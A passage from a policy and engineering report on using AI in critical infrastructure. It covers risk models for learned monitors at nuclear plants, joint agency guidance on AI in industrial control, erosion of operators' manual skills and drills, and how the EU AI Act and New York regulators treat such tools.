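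The last column is the most useful because it shows reviewers the weak points. A safety case written only to win approval could leave that column out. Several entries also change over time. The final claim, for instance, may be true at approval but false two years later, so the plant would have to update the case throughout the monitor's life.

### Whether hardware risk models suit a learned model

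Risk analysts usually assume that a standby part has a constant chance of failing when the plant needs it, and the NRC accepts this as a standard model. They estimate that chance from records of many similar parts. This works reasonably well for pumps because one pump's bearing usually wears out independently of another's. But identical copies of a learned model make the same mistake when given the same input. Their errors also depend on their operating conditions, and a software update can suddenly change their failure rate.

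An average detection rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose the model catches 80% of faults in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a change in the plant's sensors makes it miss every fault. Its average detection rate is 72%. Using that average for two redundant pumps would put the chance of both being out at about 1.25 times the chance with quarterly tests. The correct long-run figure is about 2.2 times, because in the tenth year the chance is 16 times as high. The error would be larger with more redundant pumps.

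Defenders of the method can reply that risk models already include human errors and shared causes of failure, which don't behave like mechanical wear. Analysts model these roughly, then check how much the result changes under other assumptions. They could do the same for AI by modelling good and bad years separately, but they would need to know how often bad years occur, and there may be no data on that when the plant applies for the change.

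NRC accepts worst-case estimates in place of detailed ones, so an analyst could avoid estimating the monitor's detection rate by assuming that it catches nothing. For one pump, yearly tests would then add 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, which NRC could consider if the plant's total was below 10⁻⁴. Three pumps guarding against different accidents would add just under 10⁻⁵, and four would exceed it. A plant could therefore switch up to three such pumps to yearly tests without relying on the AI, provided that it also met the other four principles. For more than three, the safety of the change would depend on a detection rate that regulators say nobody can yet quantify.

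This approach works for a monitor because, apart from false alarms, which staff can count, the worst a monitor can do is stay silent. An AI that controls equipment can do more harm than one that does nothing, for example by closing a valve at the wrong moment. It may cause accidents that the risk model does not include, so setting its reliability to zero does not give the worst case.

Such an AI controller would need a simple protective device like the one that reduced the 30,000 facility-years of evidence to a manageable amount. An analyst could then include the AI in the risk model as a source of demands on that device.

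## Joint government guidance on AI in industrial control, and the loss of operators' skill

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives general advice to operators of all kinds of critical infrastructure. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have a regulator that can refuse a change before it happens. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Although these are security agencies, they use "safety" to mean the physical safety of people and equipment, and much of their advice concerns ordinary faults.

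They organise it under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what it would do to the plant's data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and continued testing.
4. Build oversight and failsafes into the AI and the systems around it.

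The second principle includes the question of whether an established, simpler tool would do the job, which is easy to skip after a supplier's demonstration. NSA (2025) went further in its announcement, advising operators to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### The agencies' table of risks

The guidance lists ten risks, along with the effects of each and the sections that address it. Four of these risks relate directly to margin erosion.

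| Risk | What the agencies warn of | Effects they list |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | New data or a changed process makes the model less accurate | Lost productivity, lower safety and availability |
| Dependency | Staff miss what the AI misses, and lose the skill to run equipment without it | Dependence on technology, harder troubleshooting |
| Complexity | AI usually makes the whole system more complex | Risks to physical safety, harder troubleshooting |
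| Unreliability | AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and can invent data | Unsafe conditions, equipment damage, halted production, cascading failures |

The entry for dependency is oddly mild. Its listed effects do not include safety, although a crew that can no longer run a plant by hand endangers the public if the AI fails. CISA and its partners cite only staff education as a remedy, whereas for unreliability they also cite testing, monitoring and failsafes.

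The table also does not show how likely each risk is or how fast it develops, so an operator can use it as a checklist but not to decide which risk should get the most money.

### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest warning is that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Their main reason is that a model can produce a plausible but false answer, which an operator may act on. Engineers also usually build some randomness into the models, so the same question can get different answers. One correct answer in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct.

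Safety decisions are harder to define. Shutting a valve on a gas main is clearly one, but a maintenance schedule can also affect safety without anyone touching a control, as in the nuclear regulators' example of turbine maintenance. The agencies list optimising such schedules among the useful things language models can do. An operator could let the model draft schedules but require any change that lengthens an inspection interval or removes a backup to go through the same approval as an engineer's proposal.

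Newer models may make things up less often, but the operator would still have to show how often they do so in its own plant and under unusual conditions. This again raises the problem of measuring rare failures.

### Testing, monitoring and failsafes

Section 2.4 of the guidance covers adding AI to an existing plant. Old equipment may not supply data in a form the model can use, and the model may respond too slowly for the process it is meant to control. The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. They want operators to limit how much AI actively controls processes without a person involved, and to have failsafes that return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control.

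Section 3.3 sets out an order for testing. The operator starts with a simplified test system, then moves to realistic equipment outside the live plant, including real hardware as the system matures. The AI goes into the live plant for more tests only after "sufficient testing". The order is sensible, but the agencies do not say how much testing is sufficient, and a supplier and a regulator could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand. The section covers only tests of the AI, with no provision for timing how quickly the fallback or the staff respond.

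Section 4.1, on monitoring, advises operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs, define safe limits, and identify the states in which the AI gives wrong answers. Anyone planning to switch the AI off especially needs the list of what relies on it, because another program may have come to depend on its output.

One piece of the monitoring advice could reduce a safety margin. The agencies suggest that as their processes mature, operators can replace fixed safety thresholds with anomaly detection, in which software learns what is normal and flags departures from it. This can find subtler faults, but if a bearing warms by half a degree a month, a detector retrained every month may learn to treat the rising temperature as normal, while a fixed limit would eventually trip. Rasmussen wanted the boundary of safe operation to be explicit and visible,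 so it seems wiser to add anomaly detection and keep the fixed limits.

The agencies also want people to take part in important decisions, both to catch errors and to stay in practice for an emergency. The second reason is doubtful for fast controllers. A program that acts every five minutes, as Google's cooling controller did, would need 96 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and few people would still be considering each one carefully by the end. Even careful approval exercises judgement more than manual skills, such as starting a pump. The agencies propose thresholds for human intervention when the AI is changing control logic. This spares operators most of the approvals, but it also removes most of the practice.

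In Section 4.2, the agencies state that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that operators must cover these in their safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Elsewhere they advise setting performance thresholds below which the plant switches to a system without AI. They set no time limit for the switch, although at a cooling plant a slow fallback could take over too late. An auditor could still ask for the written bypass procedure, the date staff last used it and how long it took.

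### The generator example

The guidance includes a fictional case in which an organisation considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. This case is the most concrete part of the document, and an auditor could check some of its requirements straight away.

| Requirement or target | Whether an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Protect the collected data and log access | Yes, from system records |
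| Use no more than 80% of network bandwidth | Yes, at any time |
| Detect potential failures 30 days ahead | Only for failures that happen, and with no stated share to detect |
| Keep erroneous alarms rare | Not until someone gives a number |
| Cut downtime by 25% | Yes, given an agreed baseline |
| Cut maintenance costs by 15% | Yes, from the accounts |
| Raise overall equipment effectiveness by 10% | Only after someone settles whether this means 10% or 10 percentage points |

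Nearly all the numbers measure savings or computing. Detection of failures has to be "reliable", with no figure attached.

The missing figure matters because a supplier can easily reduce false alarms by making the model less sensitive, but the model will then miss more failures. A contract based on the example would penalise false alarms without setting a figure for missed failures. Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a utility has 20 generators, the model checks each one daily, and 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm. The 7,300 checks a year produce about seven false alarms. If the 20 generators have one real failure a year between them, roughly seven alarms in eight are false. The agencies rightly advise operators to make this comparison.

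The proposed monitoring has a similar gap. The agencies suggest applying statistical process control, which flags values outside their usual range, to the model's predictions of downtime. This would catch a model that suddenly predicts ten times the normal downtime, but not one that keeps predicting normal downtime while a generator wears out. To find that fault, staff would have to compare the predictions with the wear they see when they open a generator for planned maintenance, which the AI is supposed to reduce.

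### What a missed failure adds

The one risk the agencies name in their example is that wrong predictions lead the organisation to replace equipment too early. That waste is visible in the organisation's spending, but a project can miss more failures and still meet its targets for downtime and cost.

In this invented case, a generator's planned maintenance takes 90 hours a year at $1,000 an hour. The generator fails once every 20 years on average, and each failure takes 200 hours to repair and costs $200,000. The utility buys an AI system for $10,000 a year and cuts planned maintenance to 55 hours. The AI misses some faults that the old schedule would have prevented, and failures double to one every ten years.

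| Average per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 90 hours | 55 hours |
| Downtime from failures | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| **Total downtime** | **100 hours** | **75 hours (−25%)** |
| Planned maintenance cost | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Repairs after failures | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| AI system | none | $10,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$100,000** | **$85,000 (−15%)** |

The project meets the downtime and cost targets exactly, but with twice as many failures. It would look even better at first, because a generator that fails once in ten years on average has about a 60% chance of running for its first five years without a failure.

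Even in a fleet of twenty such generators, failures would rise only from one a year to two. A utility that knew the old rate exactly would still need about 12 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level.

A target for total downtime also counts planned and unplanned hours equally, though an unplanned hour can do far more harm. A utility can schedule maintenance for a mild week in spring, but a generator is more likely to break down when it is working hard. If the generator is the backup for a waterworks, it may fail during the power cut it was there to cover.

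The example could be fixed fairly easily by adding a minimum share of failures that the AI must warn of, a separate count of failures that came without a warning, and the number of unwarned failures that would bring back the old maintenance schedule. It should also list the faults that develop in less than 30 days, since no model can give a month's notice of them. At the old failure rate, the fleet would take about ten years to have ten failures. Even if the AI warned of nine of them, its true detection rate could be as low as 56%. Testing the AI on recorded failures from other utilities would give an earlier but rougher estimate.

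### Evidence on skill erosion

The agencies' warning about lost manual skills is plausible, but they cite no study to support it. Their reference list contains a blog post on network access, slides on a safety standard and a tutorial on language model settings.

Some evidence suggests that organisations already have limited ability to operate manually. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, calls for making resilience a central aim of American policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), it cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Respondents were judging their own employers, and the coalition uses the figure to support its policy position.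 The figure also doesn't show that operators lost skills, because an organisation may have too few staff, or equipment that nobody could ever run by hand.

Staff numbers alone can limit a plant to about two days of running without its automation. Suppose a plant needs two operators at a time with automation and five without it, and employs 12. Covering five posts for 48 hours takes 240 hours of work, which the 12 can provide by working two ten-hour shifts each. Covering them for a full week takes 840 hours, but 12 people working 60 hours each can provide only 720. A utility that cut staff because AI made them unnecessary on ordinary days also shortened the time it can run without AI, even if every operator is as skilled as before.

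A cyberattack on more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026 tested whether operators could still run them by hand. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater stations but continued operating manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running after the attack affected automated controls. Braham's plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts the outage at nearly two hours and reports no physical damage.

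This is encouraging about short interruptions at small utilities, though no one had to keep up manual work for weeks. Only four cities had publicly described what happened, and the state was still working out how many of the others had disruptions. The attack hit communications and automated controls, with no report that AI was involved, so it isn't evidence of whether AI makes operators worse at manual work.

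To test the agencies' warning, a utility would have to compare operators who use AI with operators who do not. A company with many similar sites could introduce the AI at randomly chosen sites first and give operators at every site the same exercise. Timing one crew before the AI arrives and again two years later is easier, but the results would be harder to interpret. A slowdown could be due to the AI, retirements, new equipment or a harder test, and a crew that had seen the exercise before might do better on it despite a real loss of skill.

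Such a study need not be large. Suppose operators take ten minutes on average to bring a simulated plant under manual control, with a standard deviation of three minutes. Testing about 36 operators with AI and 36 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute slowdown. Recording only whether operators pass or fail is much less sensitive, and would take about 140 operators in each group to detect a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 85%.

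The study should also separate two problems that the agencies put in the same row of their table. An operator may accept bad advice while the AI is running, or may be unable to cope once it has stopped. Testing for the first problem requires a simulator in which the AI sometimes gives wrong advice, and testing for the second requires one with the AI switched off. An operator could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a new operator trained with the AI might spot its mistakes quickly but never have balanced a network by hand.

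Some loss of skill is acceptable. Nobody needs to practise a task that conventional automation will take over when the AI stops, and some control tasks are too fast for a human to do. The skills worth protecting are those that the plant's fallback procedures depend on, so an operator can use those procedures to list them.

### Manual-operation drills

In a manual-operation drill, staff run all or part of a plant without its usual automation. This both maintains and measures their skill at manual operation. The December 2025 guidance advises operators to train staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses, and to maintain their competence while working with the AI. This advice comes close to recommending drills but stops short of it.

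CISA went further in 2026 for a different reason. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* describes a programme, launched on 5 May, that asks operators to assume that attackers are already inside their control networks and that outside help is unavailable. Operators should plan to run safely for "weeks to months while isolated", and practise replacing systems or moving to manual operation in case isolation fails. On 28 July, CISA and its Australian, British and Canadian partners published more detailed advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). Its final steps are to create and test an isolation plan.

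The programme is about attacks, but isolation would also cut off any AI that runs in a supplier's cloud. A utility that relies on such AI could lose it for months, when operations are already difficult. The December guidance advises asking suppliers whether their AI can work on site without a continuous connection, and a utility can test their answers in a drill.

Matthew Rogers, an industrial control expert at CISA, said in September that plans need testing: "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. He said short, isolated tests can mislead, but still advised organisations to start small. CISA was then assessing how well operators could isolate and recover their systems. In October it was preparing a programme of tabletop exercises, MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery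 Exercises* reports. These exercises are inexpensive and safe, but participants only talk through an emergency and don't operate the equipment.

| Exercise | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Who decides, and which procedure applies | Whether anyone can carry it out |
| Simulator with the AI off | Speed and accuracy in rare or dangerous conditions | Stuck valves, missing keys, wrong labels |
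| Simulator with bad AI advice | Whether staff notice and overrule it | How alert they are when they expect no test |
| Live plant run by hand | People, procedures and equipment together | Conditions too dangerous to create |

Live drills carry some risk because a tired or out-of-practice operator can cause the accident the drill is meant to prevent. A utility can begin with one pumping station on a quiet day and have someone ready to restore the automation. It should also decide in advance what result would require changes. For example, if the crew must keep a tank's water level within limits for 12 hours but manages only eight, the utility needs more practice, more staff or less reliance on the AI.

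The annual number of drills is a poor measure on its own. If a plant has 30 operators and trains three of them each quarter, everyone gets a turn only once in two and a half years. If managers always choose the same experienced three, the other 27 get no practice, but the annual count is the same. Auditors should therefore ask for the longest time any operator on the duty roster has gone without running the plant by hand. Drills should use the ordinary roster, including night shifts.

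Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that Chris Butera of CISA described the aim as keeping essential services running manually or through alternative control software. Either can work, but a utility that always falls back on the alternative software will keep it in good order while its staff's manual skills continue to fade.

### Voluntary advice and NIST's plans

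The joint guidance is voluntary. Its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and does not change existing law. An insurer, a customer or a regulator could still use it as a list of questions to ask operators. The bandwidth limit shows that the agencies can write a requirement precise enough to check.

More detailed advice may come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose publications are a common reference for American industry. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) announced plans for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt NIST's general framework for AI risk to that field. The profile is meant to help operators choose ways to manage risk and tell developers and suppliers what they require.

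The plan covers several of the technical problems in earlier cases. Its examples include plant monitoring that checks for conditions outside the range in which engineers verified it, optimisers that degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors, and robots with predictable fail-safe controllers. The plan is also meant to provide practical, measurable steps. It does not address whether the supervisors who receive an alert will still know what to do, but NIST has invited operators to point out gaps.

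Other NIST projects overlap with it. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026) describes a planned revision of NIST's guide to operational technology security that would add advice on AI. A separate profile on AI and cybersecurity had drawn more than 1,400 comments by spring 2026, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST also plans to update its advice on responding to incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a possible second part would cover AI that malfunctions or takes unintended actions without any attack. This second part would help operators with the bypass procedures that the joint guidance recommends but does not describe.

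International standards are also incomplete. *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, from ANSI, the body that coordinates American standards, finds that no single standard yet covers AI risk assessment in operational technology from end to end. The committee behind IEC 61508, the safety standard that recommends probabilistic testing, is helping to develop ISO/IEC TS 22440, a standard on AI and functional safety. Until such standards exist, each operator must set its own figures for missed failures, fallback times and practice.

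## The EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike the joint guidance. Adopted in 2024, it sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, with fines for breaking them. This class includes some AI used in critical infrastructure, which must meet the requirements from 2 December 2027, but the class leaves out several of the tools most likely to erode safety margins.

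### Which systems are high-risk

The sectors listed in point 2 of the Act's Annex III are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Digital infrastructure includes data centres and cloud services. AI in railways and aviation may still be high-risk under a separate part of the Act, which covers products that already have their own EU safety rules.

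The most detailed guide to this category is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 with no formal timetable for adopting it. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The draft excludes AI in the nuclear parts of a power station from the category, but AI in the station's ordinary electrical equipment could be included.

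Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if a national government has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a city's waterworks and fall outside the rules in a small town. Suppliers may not know which customers have been identified as critical, since operators don't have to tell them. The Commission responds that suppliers can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, and that operators can demand this in a contract without revealing their status.

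The system must also be a safety component. Recital 55, reproduced by DATUREX, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function", such as a fire alarm in a cloud computing centre. The draft lists six functions that qualify: detecting danger, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing its consequences, and supervising another safety system. Tools that only inform people or optimise cost and efficiency do not qualify.

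Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm if the AI failed. This is reasonable at the time of the assessment, but backups deteriorate. A supplier classifies its system before putting it on the market, and the backup that kept the system out of the high-risk class may stop working five years later without anyone reviewing the classification.

### A pressure controller, a maintenance predictor and a demand forecaster

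An AI system that monitors water pressure is high-risk, since both the recital and the draft give it as an example. A program that controls the pressure is harder to classify. If it sets pump speeds to save electricity, while separate relief valves prevent bursts, it looks like an optimiser and is probably not high-risk. It probably is high-risk if its purpose includes keeping the pressure below a dangerous level. Under the recital's wording, however, a controller that the network cannot run without is "necessary" and so might not be a safety component, even though its failure would do more damage than a monitor's.

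Low pressure can also let dirty groundwater seep into the pipes, which harms people without damaging the network. The recital covers direct protection of people's health, but the draft's test focuses on the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission would probably still include a system that could cause this harm, because it includes a program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

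The draft appears inconsistent about maintenance. It lists detecting worn parts that need replacement as a safety function if neglecting them could directly lead to physical harm. But its examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that predicts maintenance needs for gas pipelines and another that does so for roads. The Commission reasons that other safeguards remain in place, because the pipeline's safety systems still work independently and the road tool is one of several precautions.

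That reasoning holds only while the other safeguards stay in place. Suppose a gas company buys a predictor to supplement its inspections, then halves the inspections because the predictor works well. The predictor now replaces some of the inspections that kept it out of the high-risk class. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. It is unclear whether relying more heavily on the same predictions counts as a change of purpose.

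The demand forecaster is the clearest of the three. The draft places it outside the rules because other systems handle the core safety functions. The draft also excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, although it states that errors could affect grid stability and lead to supply failures. Elia's learned estimate of reserve needs is similar to that program, but it helps set the reserve directly instead of only informing planners. Elia's estimate and PJM's demand forecasts would probably fall outside the rules too.

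| Tool | Likely classification at a critical operator | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure monitor | High-risk | Little, since the Act's recital names it |
| Water-pressure controller | High-risk if it guards against dangerous pressure | A purpose limited to saving energy |
| Maintenance predictor | Uncertain, but outside in the draft's pipeline example | Removal of inspections or other safeguards |
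| Demand forecaster | Not high-risk | A direct role in a safety function |

The Court of Justice could interpret "safety component" differently. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, also covered parts whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. If the court gave this part of the definition more weight, it might include controllers and some forecasting systems. The draft also treats human involvement unevenly. It states that having a person in the loop does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use. But it counts one program that detects grid anomalies as high-risk because the program supports critical decisions, and excludes another partly because an operator checks the results.

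### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system that meets the definition can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

These exemptions will rarely apply to a true safety component, because the Commission reads them narrowly. Under its reading, a program that scores or ranks data goes beyond a procedural task, and one that gives a specific recommendation goes beyond a preparatory task. Software that ranks pipes by their risk of bursting would therefore not qualify, though software that files inspection photographs by location might.

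The supplier decides whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. These duties apply only to systems that would otherwise be high-risk. A supplier that concludes its forecaster was never a safety component appears to have neither duty, so there is no public record of the tools excluded on this broader ground.

### What providers and operators must do

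The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer here is the infrastructure operator. A utility that builds its own model has both sets of duties. Apart from the dates, the substantive obligations did not change in 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

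| Subject | Provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and update the analysis throughout the system's life | Use the system as the instructions require |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build in automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent, trained staff with authority to intervene |
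| Robustness (Article 15) | Declare the system's accuracy and make it resilient to errors and faults | Supply suitable input data, where it controls them |
| Monitoring (Articles 72 and 26) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Watch how the system works and tell the provider about risks |
| Serious incidents (Articles 73 and 26) | Report them to the authorities | Tell the provider, then the authorities |

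The rule most relevant to margin erosion is post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to track a system's performance after sale and actively look for problems instead of waiting for complaints. But the provider mainly sees its own software, and most of the safety margin belongs to the operator.

Suppose a water network has 10 dangerous pressure surges a year. An AI monitor catches 80% of them in time, and relief valves handle the other two. Over three years the monitor's detection rate drifts down to 60%, leaving the valves to handle four surges a year. The provider can detect this decline only by comparing the monitor's alarms with the valves' records, which the operator holds. Even with those records, six months of logs, the minimum under the Act, would cover about five surges, too few to reveal the decline, and might not include a winter. The Act requires logs to be kept for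 a period suited to the system's purpose, so a careful provider would set a retention period of several years.

The Act also doesn't specify how far accuracy must fall before the provider has to respond. It requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance. A careful provider could commit to withdrawing or repairing the monitor if its detection rate fell below 75%, but a less careful one could choose average accuracy, which might barely change even if detection fell.

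Article 15 addresses feedback loops by requiring providers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. California's wildfire models can have this problem even if they never learn during operation, because engineers retrain them on new records in which treated lines look safe. Read literally, the rule may not cover a model that stays fixed between annual updates, although the general duty to manage foreseeable risks should.

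The rules on human oversight have a similar gap. Staff must be able to stop the system safely and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But these articles do not require them to practise running the plant without the system, so their manual skills could still fade.

### Who checks

Under Article 43, providers of these systems check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control, and no outside body has to approve the systems before use. The provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules.

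A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications. The provider therefore does not have to repeat the assessment after every update, but this makes the quality of the original plan very important. Adelard's doubts about systems that keep learning apply here too.

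National market surveillance authorities can check a system after it goes on the market. They can demand the technical documentation, the data used for training and testing, and in some circumstances the source code. If a system presents a risk, even one that complies with the Act, they can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They can also review a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk, and the European Commission notes that they can impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. For a large company, the fine for breaking most high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

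These powers are strong, but the Act does not set a schedule for using them on each system. An authority is most likely to examine a system after a complaint, a reported incident or a warning from an operator. When safety margins are eroding, those signals come late. American railroads' monthly defect reports at least give their regulator something to examine before anything goes wrong.

### Whether slow erosion is a reportable incident

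Under Article 3 of the Act, a serious incident is a failure or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

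Margin erosion does not meet this definition by itself, because no incident has occurred yet. In the water example, suppose a relief valve fails once in every 100 surges that reach it, and each failure bursts a main. These failures would burst a main once every 50 years on average while the monitor worked well, and once every 25 years after it drifted. The risk has doubled, but the network still has a 67% chance of going the next ten years without a burst, and therefore without a report.

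If a main burst and flooded a street, the property damage could make the incident reportable, provided someone connected the burst to the monitor. Investigators would first find a failed relief valve, and they might stop there because the valve was supposed to work and the monitor had missed surges before without consequence.

The word "irreversible" narrows the definition further. An eight-hour blackout is serious, but the operator then restores the power. If people died of cold, the blackout would count because of the deaths. Without such harm, a provider could argue that it had nothing to report.

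Article 26 contains a duty that is better suited to gradual declines in safety. An operator that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health or safety must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using the system, even if no harm has occurred. A utility that found its monitor missing twice as many surges as before could hardly claim that this duty did not apply. But it would notice the change only if it measured the misses, and suspending the monitor is sensible only if the utility can still run safely without it.

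### The delay to December 2027 and the missing standards

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

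Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly later. Drift changes how well a model works without changing its design, so a pressure monitor installed in November 2027 could deteriorate for years without being subject to the Act's high-risk duties. Its operator would also have a reason to avoid improving it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, and the original Act gave them until August 2030. This might apply to systems at some municipal waterworks, depending on whether the waterworks count as public authorities.

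The delay was partly due to missing standards. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

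Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that that standard, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17. It concerns how a company organises its work and gives no presumption that a model is robust enough or that its monitoring would catch a decline. Providers still have to decide what the Act's general wording requires on those two points. Outsiders have also had trouble following how the standards are made, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

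### Too strict or too weak

Some critics fear that the rules will deter useful tools. The Act requires no documentation for a simple alarm that sounds at a fixed pressure, but it requires full documentation for a machine-learning monitor that detects surges earlier. The cost per customer is highest for specialised products, which have few buyers. If compliance costs a supplier €300,000, that adds €1,000 per customer for a product sold to 300 utilities, but €30,000 for one sold to ten. A small utility might then keep the simple alarm and miss surges that the better monitor would have caught.

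The Commission has limited this problem by keeping the high-risk category narrow. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure to read the category broadly. The narrow definition also gives providers an incentive to describe a product as advice or optimisation, regardless of how customers use it.

Older safety standards may be a bigger obstacle to AI in critical infrastructure than the Act. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) examines the Commission's 2021 proposal alongside IEC 61508, a standard that grades safety functions from level 1 to 4. The standard advises against AI at level 2 and above because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. A level 2 function that rarely has to act should fail fewer than 1 in 100 times it is needed. By the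 rule of three, 300 tests without a failure could support that figure, so the standard's advice has more to do with the difficulty of understanding the software than with the difficulty of collecting enough evidence.

Sovrano and Masetti argued that the Act could open infrastructure to AI that safety standards like IEC 61508 had practically excluded, such as a program that decides when to heat railway switches in winter. They expected IEC 61508 to be harmonised with EU law or replaced by 2024, but neither happened. They also thought it dangerous to hand control to programs whose reasoning nobody could follow.

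Sovrano and Masetti's comparison of the proposed Act with IEC 61508 supports the critics who think self-assessment is too weak. IEC 61508 calls for quantitative risk analysis and an assessment by an outside institution, while they described the proposed Act's approach as declarative, with the developer describing its own system. A provider has a financial interest in a favourable result, and without standards it also decides much of how its system is assessed. California, by contrast, requires independent evaluators to check utilities' wildfire work.

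Defenders of self-assessment can reply that an outside assessor would lack the same standards and might know less about the system than its developer. Waiting for one of the few assessors could also delay safety improvements. These arguments are persuasive for a monitor that supplements working alarms, because a poor assessment leaves the plant roughly as safe as before. They are much less persuasive for a controller that can open valves or start pumps, or for a monitor that an operator will use to justify fewer inspections. An outside assessment is justified in those cases, and the most important thing to examine is the operator's plan for the safeguards it intends to reduce.

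Stricter assessment would still not cover demand forecasts, reserve estimates and many maintenance tools, which are outside the high-risk class. For these, an operator can use the contract terms that the Commission suggests to critical operators and require logs, declared accuracy and lifetime monitoring from any supplier. It could add two terms that the Act lacks: a minimum detection rate, and a duty to reassess the tool before the operator removes any inspection or backup that the tool's classification relied on.

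## Reporting duties and guidance from energy regulators

Regulators can't ask a utility to reassess an AI tool they don't know about, and the EU's rules leave many such tools unregistered. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission took a first step by ordering electric, gas and water utilities to list their AI systems and disclose their policies for using them.

### What New York ordered

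Utilities had 60 days to file their first reports and must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. That put the first deadline in mid-November. The commission will use the information to decide what further regulation it needs.

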